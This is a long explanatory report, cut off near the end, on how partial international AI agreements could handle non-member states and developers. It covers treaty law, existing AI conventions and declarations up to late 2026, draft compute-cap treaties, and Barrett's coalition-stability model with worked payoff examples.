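# How partial international AI agreements deal with states and developers outside them

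## What is a partial agreement, and whom does it bind?

A partial agreement is an international agreement that leaves out at least one state or developer able to do what the agreement limits. An agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would almost certainly start out partial, because several states and many companies can train powerful models and they are unlikely to all join at once. The members therefore have to settle, ideally in the agreement itself, how they will deal with those outside it.

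Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of AI training runs. A third state, which has not signed, used to be well behind, but it has now bought enough specialised chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works through almost the same case, with the NATO states and China as the members. On the figures Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. The members therefore have between about four months and a year to react, and less if they notice the construction late.

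The third state may now take the lead, because nothing stops it from making its next training run bigger than the cap allows while the members stay within it. Or the members may abandon the cap first because they fear that this will happen. They could do so even if the outsider trains nothing. It is enough that the United States thinks, perhaps mistakenly, that China is preparing to respond to the outsider, or the other way round. Finke also assumes that the members have no technical means of shutting down one another's training runs. In that case, a great power's main reason to keep to the cap is the damage to its reputation if it breaks its word, which may matter little compared with the prospect of falling behind.

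If the United States and China agreed to cap AI development but nobody enforced the cap elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is a rough guess from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If the United States paused alone, the paper suggests, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans, and it includes a full draft agreement led by the two countries.

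They expect this to change, since they think the two powers together could bring in nearly every other state. Finke is similarly hopeful and assumes a holdout only to test the design against a pessimistic case. They may be right, but the cap is weakest before the holdouts join, and it has to survive that period.

### What a compute cap limits

The limit in this example is a compute cap, a ceiling on the total calculations used to train a model. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about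 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover a new run of either size.

Treaty drafters like to define caps in FLOP because training runs on this scale need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding and monitoring. But a compute cap does not directly limit what a model can do. Better algorithms and training data get more capability from the same number of calculations, so Finke does not expect a cap to pause AI development even if members set it below current practice. An outsider that stays under the cap can therefore still become more dangerous each year. Members can also raise the cap later, and raising it far enough would in effect end the agreement.

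### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. A state becomes bound by consenting, and consent usually requires more than a signature.

Most treaties with many members are open for signature "subject to ratification". According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs on those terms takes on no positive duties under the treaty. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A signatory that rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would probably breach this duty, but it is less clear whether one that only stockpiled chips would.

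A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it, which means depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Its parliament may have to vote first, but that vote alone does not bind the state internationally. The time between signing and ratifying lets governments pass the laws they will need. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a state can remain only a signatory indefinitely.

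A state that never signed a treaty can join it by accession, which requires only depositing a document and has the same legal effect as ratification. Under Article 15, however, a state can accede only if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to allow it, or if all the parties agree to it later. Leaving accession out of a treaty may therefore let any existing party veto a new member. In the example, if the third state later decided to accept the cap, either the United States or China might be able to keep it out.

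A state that has consented to a treaty becomes a party only when the treaty enters into force, meaning that it starts to bind. The text normally specifies when this happens. If it does not, Article 24 requires all the negotiating states to consent first, so a state that helped to write the cap could block it by doing nothing. A partial agreement can avoid this with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect once a stated number or set of states has joined. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait. That could matter for AI, where a year is a long time, but a state can normally end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

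Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a late-joining state in relation to acts completed before the treaty entered into force for that state, unless the treaty shows a different intention. The third state could therefore train a model at ten times the cap in spring and accede in autumn without breaching the treaty. Founding members that object to this would need to write a rule about existing models.

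"Non-signatory" and "non-party" mean different things. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is a signatory but not a party, while a state that joins by accession is a party even though it never signed. The stability of a cap depends on whether capable states are parties, and a large number of signatures can obscure for years whether they are.

### What the members can require of a state outside

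The parties to a partial agreement cannot bind other states by treaty alone. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent. If the United States and China wrote "no state shall exceed the cap" into their agreement, a third state that had not consented would have no new obligations.

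The next two articles treat duties and rights differently. Under Article 35, a third state takes on a duty only if the parties intend the provision to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, the law presumes that a third state assents to a right the parties mean to give it unless it indicates otherwise, and the parties may attach conditions to its use. Members can therefore use the treaty to offer an outsider a benefit, such as access to shared safety research if it admits inspectors, without waiting for it to join. They could also let an outsider accept the cap by letter without joining, which might suit a government that wants the benefits of restraint but could not get the treaty through its parliament. Once the outsider has accepted such a duty, Article 37 generally requires both its consent and the parties' consent to any change.

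Article 38 leaves one other way for a treaty rule to bind states that haven't joined the treaty. The rule can become customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law. A broad principle about AI might eventually become binding this way, but a specific number of FLOP seems unlikely to, since the members expect to revise it.

Some states have not joined the Vienna Convention. Lawyers mostly rely on customary law to apply its rules to those states. According to LegaCarta's entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the convention codifies existing customary law and so arguably binds even states that are not parties to it.

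Article 34 does not oblige members to help a state outside the agreement. It concerns what a treaty can impose on that state, and refusing to sell it chips imposes no treaty duty on it. Other agreements, such as trade agreements, may restrict such a refusal.

### Why companies are a step further away

Private companies train many of the most capable models, but a company cannot become a party to a treaty of this kind. The United Nations' Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and defines a party as a state. A cap therefore applies to a developer only through a state that has jurisdiction, or legal authority, over the company, its staff or the place where it works. In the example, the United States takes on the duty and must then pass a law, or use an existing one, that forbids American developers to exceed the cap. If a developer exceeds it, the company may have broken American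 law, but the United States is responsible to China under the treaty. The United States cannot defend itself by saying that its own law lacked the necessary powers, because Article 27 of the Convention rules out that defence.

By default, a treaty applies to the whole of each party's territory. The cap therefore covers a data centre in Texas, whoever owns it, but not a developer whose offices, staff and chips are all in the third state. A harder case is an American company that rents computing power in the third state. The cap applies to that company only if the treaty and American law extend to its conduct abroad.

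### Agreements that bind nobody

Governments often choose a declaration or a memorandum of understanding over a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify and clarify international law, is drafting guidance on how to distinguish such documents from treaties. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reports that in 2026 the Commission provisionally defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, international organisations or both that does not, as such, create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law.

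Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what its participants intended, not on its title. Fife (2026), who presented the draft as chair of the Commission's drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that a clause declaring a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" evidence of intention, but may not be enough if other provisions contradict it. Without such a clause, the reader has to weigh all the indications together, case by case. The committee also preferred "participants" to "parties", to avoid treaty vocabulary in texts that are not treaties.

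Some texts are partly binding. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct on maritime crime that are labelled non-binding except for one provision, on mutual assistance in one code and on consultations in the other. The Commission is still working out how to treat such texts. Its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, wrote that a binding provision automatically turns an agreement into a treaty, but then promised to address these exceptions in the commentary. AI negotiators might want a non-binding declaration with one binding duty, to consult when an outsider starts to build AI.

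Companies fall outside this category too. Fife reports that the committee deliberately left out wording that might have covered private entities, although it included government agencies. A joint pledge by two AI developers therefore could not count as a non-binding international agreement, but a memorandum between two governments' AI safety institutes could.

A declaration needs no ratification, so it can start at once and may attract states that would never ratify a cap. But it leaves its members with much the same legal freedom as states outside it, and a member that abandons it breaches no treaty. If reputation is the main reason states comply even with a treaty, as Finke assumes for the great powers, the practical difference between a declaration and a treaty is smaller than the legal one. A treaty still lets the other members cite a specific duty, the date from which it applied and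 the agreed terms for leaving.

### Four families of provision

The members cannot impose the cap on the third state, so they have to rely on what they can control, mostly their own conduct. Rules for joining determine who may become a party, on what terms, and how many states must consent before the cap takes effect. That number depends partly on free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Members can make staying out less attractive through sanctions and export controls on chips, or through inducements such as the security and access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues suggest. Safeguarding clauses let members exceed or suspend the cap in stated circumstances while the agreement continues. Withdrawal clauses let a member leave after giving notice, without relying on the narrow general rule about a fundamental change of circumstances.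 Review procedures let the members raise, lower or end the cap as algorithms improve and evidence about the risks comes in.

These provisions can conflict. A clause that allows the United States and China to exceed the cap once the third state has its chips protects them from being overtaken, but it also gives each of them a defensible reason to start planning a training run above the cap.

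## Which AI agreements exist or have been drafted, and who is outside them?

Governments have written few of these provisions into an agreement on AI. By late November 2026 they had signed texts on human rights, cooperation, supply chains and military use, but none that caps the size of a training run; such caps exist only in researchers' drafts. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have mostly joined different texts, and the one broad declaration that both endorsed commits them to very little.

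### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it has not entered into force, so it does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

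Under its minimum participation clause, Article 30, the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it is not a member state. At least four more signatories therefore have to ratify, and the convention would take effect three to four months later. None of the five has to be able to build advanced AI, so the EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough. That is defensible for a convention about rights, but a compute cap with only those parties would restrain almost nobody.

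The Council of Europe's web page lists the EU under "Parties" to its AI convention. The convention has no parties yet in the Vienna Convention's sense, because it has not entered into force. Until it does, Article 31 of the AI convention does not allow accession.

#### Who may join

The Council of Europe's members, the EU and eleven other states that helped draft the Council's AI convention can sign and ratify it without an invitation. The eleven include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Other states, including China, India, South Korea and Russia, would need to be invited.

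In a note from its Treaty Office, the Council of Europe (2025) explained how a state gets one:

1. The state's foreign minister normally writes to the Council's Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
2. The secretariat consults all the Council's member states, whether or not they have joined the convention, and any parties from outside the Council.
3. A group of diplomats examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments.
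4. The committee can issue the invitation only if every party to the convention agrees.
5. The state has five years to accept by depositing its document of accession. It must then help to pay for the convention's monitoring.

This procedure is far from open accession, since Andorra could keep China out by itself if it ratified. China cannot use the procedure yet, even if every signatory wanted it to join, because the committee cannot invite anyone until the convention is in force.

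The preamble sets out two aims that conflict here, creating a "globally applicable legal framework" and extending cooperation to states that "share the same values". A veto over newcomers serves the second aim and protects a human-rights treaty from states that would join without sincerely committing to it. A veto would suit a compute cap badly, because the state that members most need inside the cap may well be one whose values they distrust.

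#### What it covers, and what it leaves to outsiders

The convention would do little to restrain frontier development even if every capable state ratified it. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer in a party state could train a far larger model than any that exists today, and the convention would mostly start to apply when the developer released the model or tested it on the public.

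Each party also decides how to deal with private developers. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Article 16 comes closest to setting a limit, since it requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party makes that assessment on its own, and it concerns uses, so the article falls far short of a shared ceiling on training.

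Article 25 encourages the parties to help other states act consistently with the convention and join it, and to include them in exchanges of information about AI's risks and benefits. The convention has no measures on trade with non-parties and no safeguarding clause. The drafters arguably needed neither, because a government that gives its citizens a way to challenge an automated decision loses little if another government does not. With a compute cap, each member's willingness to comply depends much more on what outsiders are doing.

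#### Review and exit

The parties will review the convention through a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of their representatives. Article 23 requires them to consult "periodically" but sets no interval. The Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Each party must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and the timing of both the meetings and the reports is independent of what AI systems can do.

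Amending the text is harder, because the Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment and then every party has to accept it. A party from outside the Council, such as the United States if it ratified, would have no seat on that committee but could block an amendment by not accepting it.

Leaving is much easier. Under Article 35, a party can denounce the convention at any time without giving a reason, and its obligations end between three and four months later. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took about as long. Under the same rules, members of a compute cap would need unanimity to tighten it, but any one of them could be out within four months.

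### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has backed a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the intergovernmental organisation, which will be based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and China's foreign minister signed for China. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), an Arabic-language report, also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Belarus and Serbia, and reports ten African and twelve Asian members.

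The United States is outside. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and could have signed the Council's convention at any time, but by October 2026 it had signed only the Shanghai agreement.

Xinhua reported that the 29 countries became "founding members" by signing. They may count as members within the organisation, but whether they are already parties to the agreement depends on whether it requires ratification. The broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua nor the official notice on EIN Presswire, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), mentions a limit on what members may build, terms for later members, a policy towards states outside or a review.

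The organisation is therefore a place to negotiate, at least at first. If the United States and China ever agreed on a cap, China could use this standing forum to persuade Russia, Brazil and Indonesia to follow it. China could just as easily use the forum to build a separate set of rules without the United States.

### Groupings and declarations

The United States has also built a group without its main rival. Pax Silica, which it leads, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips to data centres. The group began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were early signatories, and India signed in February 2026, so newcomers can join by signing, though in practice they need American agreement. The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

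China is outside Pax Silica and objects to exclusive groupings. It has some reason to, since Pax Silica is partly meant to make its members less dependent on suppliers that could use that dependence against them. The founding declaration does not restrain the members' own AI development. But the members make or control much of what a large data centre needs, so they could put real pressure on a state that stayed outside a compute cap. China would probably not trust them with that role unless it had some say in how they carried it out.

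Close to ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at an international AI summit hosted by India in February 2026. Its commitments are voluntary and largely about spreading access to AI and its benefits. A government joins by endorsing the text and loses nothing by staying out. Governments can revisit the subject at later summits, but the declaration sets no limit for them to review.

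The summits on responsible military AI lost the endorsement of both the United States and China as their texts became more specific. Both countries endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text's twenty principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and the sharing of information about national oversight.

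Three summits are weak evidence that capable states leave as soon as a text asks something of them, and the United States changed government between the second and the third. But at A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a similar problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The declaration has no clause that deals with this, but it is not binding, so the endorsing states can ignore it if an adversary gets ahead.

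### What the United States and China have agreed with each other

Nine months after A Coruña, the United States and China were discussing human control of military AI on their own. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they had already set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI dialogue.

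US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which gave 27 November as the date of the second. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

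These steps are modest and set no limits. The incident line could still help with one danger in Finke's scenario, that one great power abandons a cap because it wrongly believes the other is about to. With a working line, it could ask the other first, though it might not believe the answer.

#### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described two different rules, according to Reuters' account in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second rule leaves much more room for autonomous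 weapons.

China has confirmed less than this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view and does not mention weapons or military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. Shortly after the meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had yet to release its own account.

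The evidence that there was an agreement is mainly one American minister's word, supported by a looser Chinese statement, though he may well be reporting it accurately. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls a precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new rule would cover many more operations, which makes it harder to define. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

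If the understanding is only oral, it would fall outside the International Law Commission's provisional definition of a non-legally binding agreement, which covers written agreements. The understanding has no published terms for other states to accept. Russia's president met both leaders later that day, but Bessent did not describe Russia as part of the understanding.

#### What they only discussed

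The meeting produced only statements of intent on regulating AI more generally. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what these would be, and added that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead in AI and that the understanding on military decisions was unrelated to that competition. The clearest written commitment from the meeting was to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, but the Chinese account does not link that plan to AI.

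At the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Trump's statements are hard to reconcile, but they would be consistent if he were willing to accept a limited arrangement with China while refusing anything run by an international body or open to the whole world.

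If that reading is right, the first agreement will most likely be bilateral, with every other state outside it. Such a deal would be quicker to negotiate. But it would need a way to bring in other states later, and an American government that dislikes global regulation might resist including one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The drafts that would limit development

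Four drafts and scenarios from researchers go much further than anything governments have signed. No government has adopted any of them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban large training runs, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would start with the United States and China and aim for nearly universal membership.

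In Finke's July 2026 scenario, a broader group, the NATO states and China, founds an agreement to cap compute. The agreement would include developers in the United States, China, Britain, France and Canada from the start. It would leave out Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), proposes a full treaty text. The treaty would ban the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation and create an international organisation to enforce the ban. Members would also prepare and test emergency response plans. As the title suggests, the cap is meant to be global, so the draft addresses states in general and does not depend on a particular founding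 group.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would let developers train above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight, with audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. States that already have such an institute are the natural first members. The network that governments launched in November 2024 did not include China, so China would have to join it or accept some equivalent.

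The choice between a ban and a conditional limit affects how exposed members are to outsiders. Under a ban, a member gives up larger training runs immediately, while outsiders can go ahead with them. Under the conditional treaty, a member can keep pace with outsiders, with more paperwork and some delay, until the overseers order a pause. A conditional treaty might be easier to join, but it would be hardest to uphold when a pause is ordered, because members would have just learned that the technology is dangerous and perhaps also how powerful it is.

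The table sets the existing arrangements beside the drafts.

| Agreement | Limit on AI development | States in, or expected | Capable states outside | Status, joining and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None; most research before release is outside its scope | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | China, India and South Korea; the United States has signed but not ratified | Not in force. States that did not help draft it need an invitation and every party's consent. Conference of the Parties at no fixed interval |
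| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | None announced | 29 signatories, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, in a project led by China | United States | Signed in July 2026. No joining or review terms in the official announcements |
| Pax Silica (from 2025) | None in the founding declaration | United States, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, India and others | China | Non-binding. States join by signing, in practice with American agreement |
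| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | None | Close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither of the two leaders | Voluntary. States join by endorsing it; later summits can return to the subject |
| Military AI declaration, A Coruña (2026) | None; principles for military use | 35 states | United States and China | Non-binding. One of a series of summits |
| US–China dialogue and Shenzhen understanding (2026) | None; human involvement in major military actions, on Bessent's account | United States and China | All others | No published text for the Shenzhen understanding and no route for third states. The dialogue holds further rounds |
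| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, and on some research | United States and China, then nearly all states | Few, if it works as intended | Draft |
| Finke (2026) | Compute cap | NATO states and China | Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and others at first | Scenario |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Ban above a compute threshold | States in general | None intended | Draft |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Audits above a compute threshold, with a power to pause | Probably states with AI safety institutes first | China, unless it joins the network | Proposal |

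## How many members does an agreement need to hold together?

The drafts differ widely on how many states should found an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues would start with two and Finke with more than thirty, while Miotti and Wasil address every state at once. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties. Their best-known result is that an agreement may keep only a few members when restraint is expensive and everyone shares its benefits, even if every state would gain from a larger agreement.

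Nobody can force a state to join a treaty, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members stay because it is in their interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two tests economists use. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. An agreement that fails the first test will probably shrink, and one that fails the second will probably grow.

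### Ten identical states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works this out for about the simplest possible case. To illustrate its model with invented numbers, suppose ten identical states can each either restrain their AI development or carry on. When one state restrains, every state, including itself, gains 1, and the restraining state loses 3.5. A state that restrains alone ends up 2.5 worse off, so none will restrain alone. If all ten restrain, each gains 10, loses 3.5 and ends up 6.5 better off.

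In Barrett's model, states first decide whether to join the agreement. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Barrett deliberately makes the generous assumption that members always keep their promises, to find out whether free riding would be a problem even without cheating.

| States restraining | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
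|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (no others) |

A coalition of four passes both tests. It is the smallest group whose members gain from restraint, and each gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop and everyone ends up with 0. Leaving therefore makes a member 0.5 worse off, so no member leaves. An outsider gets 4 without restraining itself but would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so no outsider joins.

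A coalition of five fails the first test because each member gets 1.5 by staying but would get 4 by leaving, since the remaining four would still find restraint worthwhile. A member that leaves saves the 3.5 cost of restraint and loses only the 1 that its own restraint was worth to it, a gain of 2.5. The gain is the same with six members or ten.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. Here that ratio is 3.5 divided by 1, so the stable number is four. With a coalition of four, the ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65, and most of the 26 goes to the six states outside it. Each state would like the agreement to exist but would prefer not to join. Barrett compares this to the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve.

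Larger agreements can also be stable, but mostly when they achieve little. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, the stable number would be ten. A group of nine would lose by continuing, so every member would know that its departure would end the agreement. But with full membership, the ten states together would gain only 5, or 0.5 each. Barrett concludes that states are least able to cooperate on the problems where they would gain most from it.

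Repeated dealings help less than one might expect. In principle, patient states can keep any number of members in line by threatening to stop cooperating after a lapse, but Barrett questions whether they would carry out the threat. Suppose one of the ten lapses, and the agreed penalty is that it must restrain itself for a turn while the other nine do not. The nine would get 1 each during that turn, but 6.5 each if they forgave the lapse at once. They would probably forgive it, and a state thinking of lapsing can work this out. In a group of four, the punishers would get 1 each by imposing the penalty and only 0.5 by forgiving, so they would have no reason to relent.

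This is a strict standard. A much larger agreement can hold if states believe that one departure would set off others until only a handful of members remained. But it is hard to predict whether they would believe this.

### Making it costly to stay out

Members can also make leaving less attractive by penalising outsiders. A member that leaves the full agreement raises its payoff from 6.5 to 9, and a penalty of 2.5 on every outsider cancels that gain. Barrett assumes that a state joins if joining does not make it worse off, so a penalty of exactly 2.5 makes full membership stable. In practice, a drafter would want some margin and set the penalty at 3.

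This leaves out the harm a penalty does to the members who impose it. If the penalty is a trade ban, the members lose trade too, and they may be tempted to let a stubborn outsider off. And when nobody has joined yet, there is no coalition to impose a penalty, and no state gains by joining first. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly find that agreements tying trade to a shared goal create, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

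### All ten or nobody

A minimum participation clause looks like an easier solution. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states ratify it. Each state would then get 0 by staying out and 6.5 by joining the other nine, so full membership passes the stability tests without any penalty.

If nine states ratify and the tenth refuses, the clause requires the nine to return to unrestrained development, which gets them 0 each. But they could get 5.5 each by restraining without the tenth, so they would rather drop the clause and agree on a treaty for nine. If the tenth state expects this, it stays out and gets 9. The clause deters free riding only if the remaining states would actually return to unrestrained development when too few ratify. In this example, they would do so only with a threshold of four, which is the number of states that could sustain an agreement without the clause.

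Renegotiation takes time, though, because the nine would need new signatures and perhaps new parliamentary votes. The holdout gets its 9 only once they have finished. AI moves fast, so that delay could hurt the holdout too, which makes the threat somewhat more believable than in the model.

Barrett suspects that most of these clauses have the more modest role of helping states to coordinate, since most treaties end up with more parties than the clause requires. If the treaty bound each state as it ratified, the first would lose 2.5 until others followed, and even three together would lose 0.5 each. With a threshold of four, a government can ratify early without that risk. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise treats the clauses as an answer to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

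Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) are more hopeful in *Endogenous minimum participation*. In their model, states choose the threshold before deciding whether to join, and the threshold helps sustain a partial coalition. The disagreement seems to be about whether states can commit to a threshold, and Barrett's example of nine states shows why they might later abandon it.

### What real treaties require

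To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Small consumers could not bring it into force without large ones. It opened for signature in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. No single government could block it, but it could also have taken effect without the states that held most of the weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The United States ratified it only days before it took effect, and Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified it several months after.

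The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went furthest in the other direction, since it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* identifies them as the states that had nuclear research or power reactors when the treaty was negotiated. The list made some sense, because a test ban without the nuclear powers would not achieve much, but it also allowed any one of the 44 governments to keep the treaty from taking effect.

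Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Egypt have signed but have no ratification now in place, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

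Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, it did so to match the American position. Other ratifications cannot make up for this. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but it brought entry into force no closer because Tonga is not among the 44.

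The test ban also offers some support for Barrett's objection. The 179 states did not start testing in response to the missing nine. They kept building the treaty's monitoring network, and Kommersant reports that more than 90% of its 337 facilities are operating. This evidence is fairly weak, since most of these states had no bombs to test and gave up little. The delay also holds up on-site inspections, which can't begin until the treaty is in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that one state's return to testing could lead others to follow.

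An AI treaty that named every state with a large data centre would risk the same deadlock, and its list would go out of date faster. Reactors take years to build, whereas the outsider in Finke's scenario becomes a serious competitor after buying chips and constructing one building. A threshold of two-thirds of the world's AI computing power would adjust automatically. But American companies own so much of it that the threshold could hardly be met without the United States and might well be met without China.

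A short list of required members seems better, perhaps the United States and China by name plus a modest number of others. This would give each country a veto, but they already have one in practice if a cap without them would not restrain much.

Speed also matters more for an AI agreement than it did for these treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force, and a halt by the United States and China alone might not last that long.

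### When one outsider is enough

In Barrett's model, each additional state that exercises restraint adds the same benefit, however many others already do. Whether this holds for AI depends largely on how likely a single project is to cause a catastrophe.

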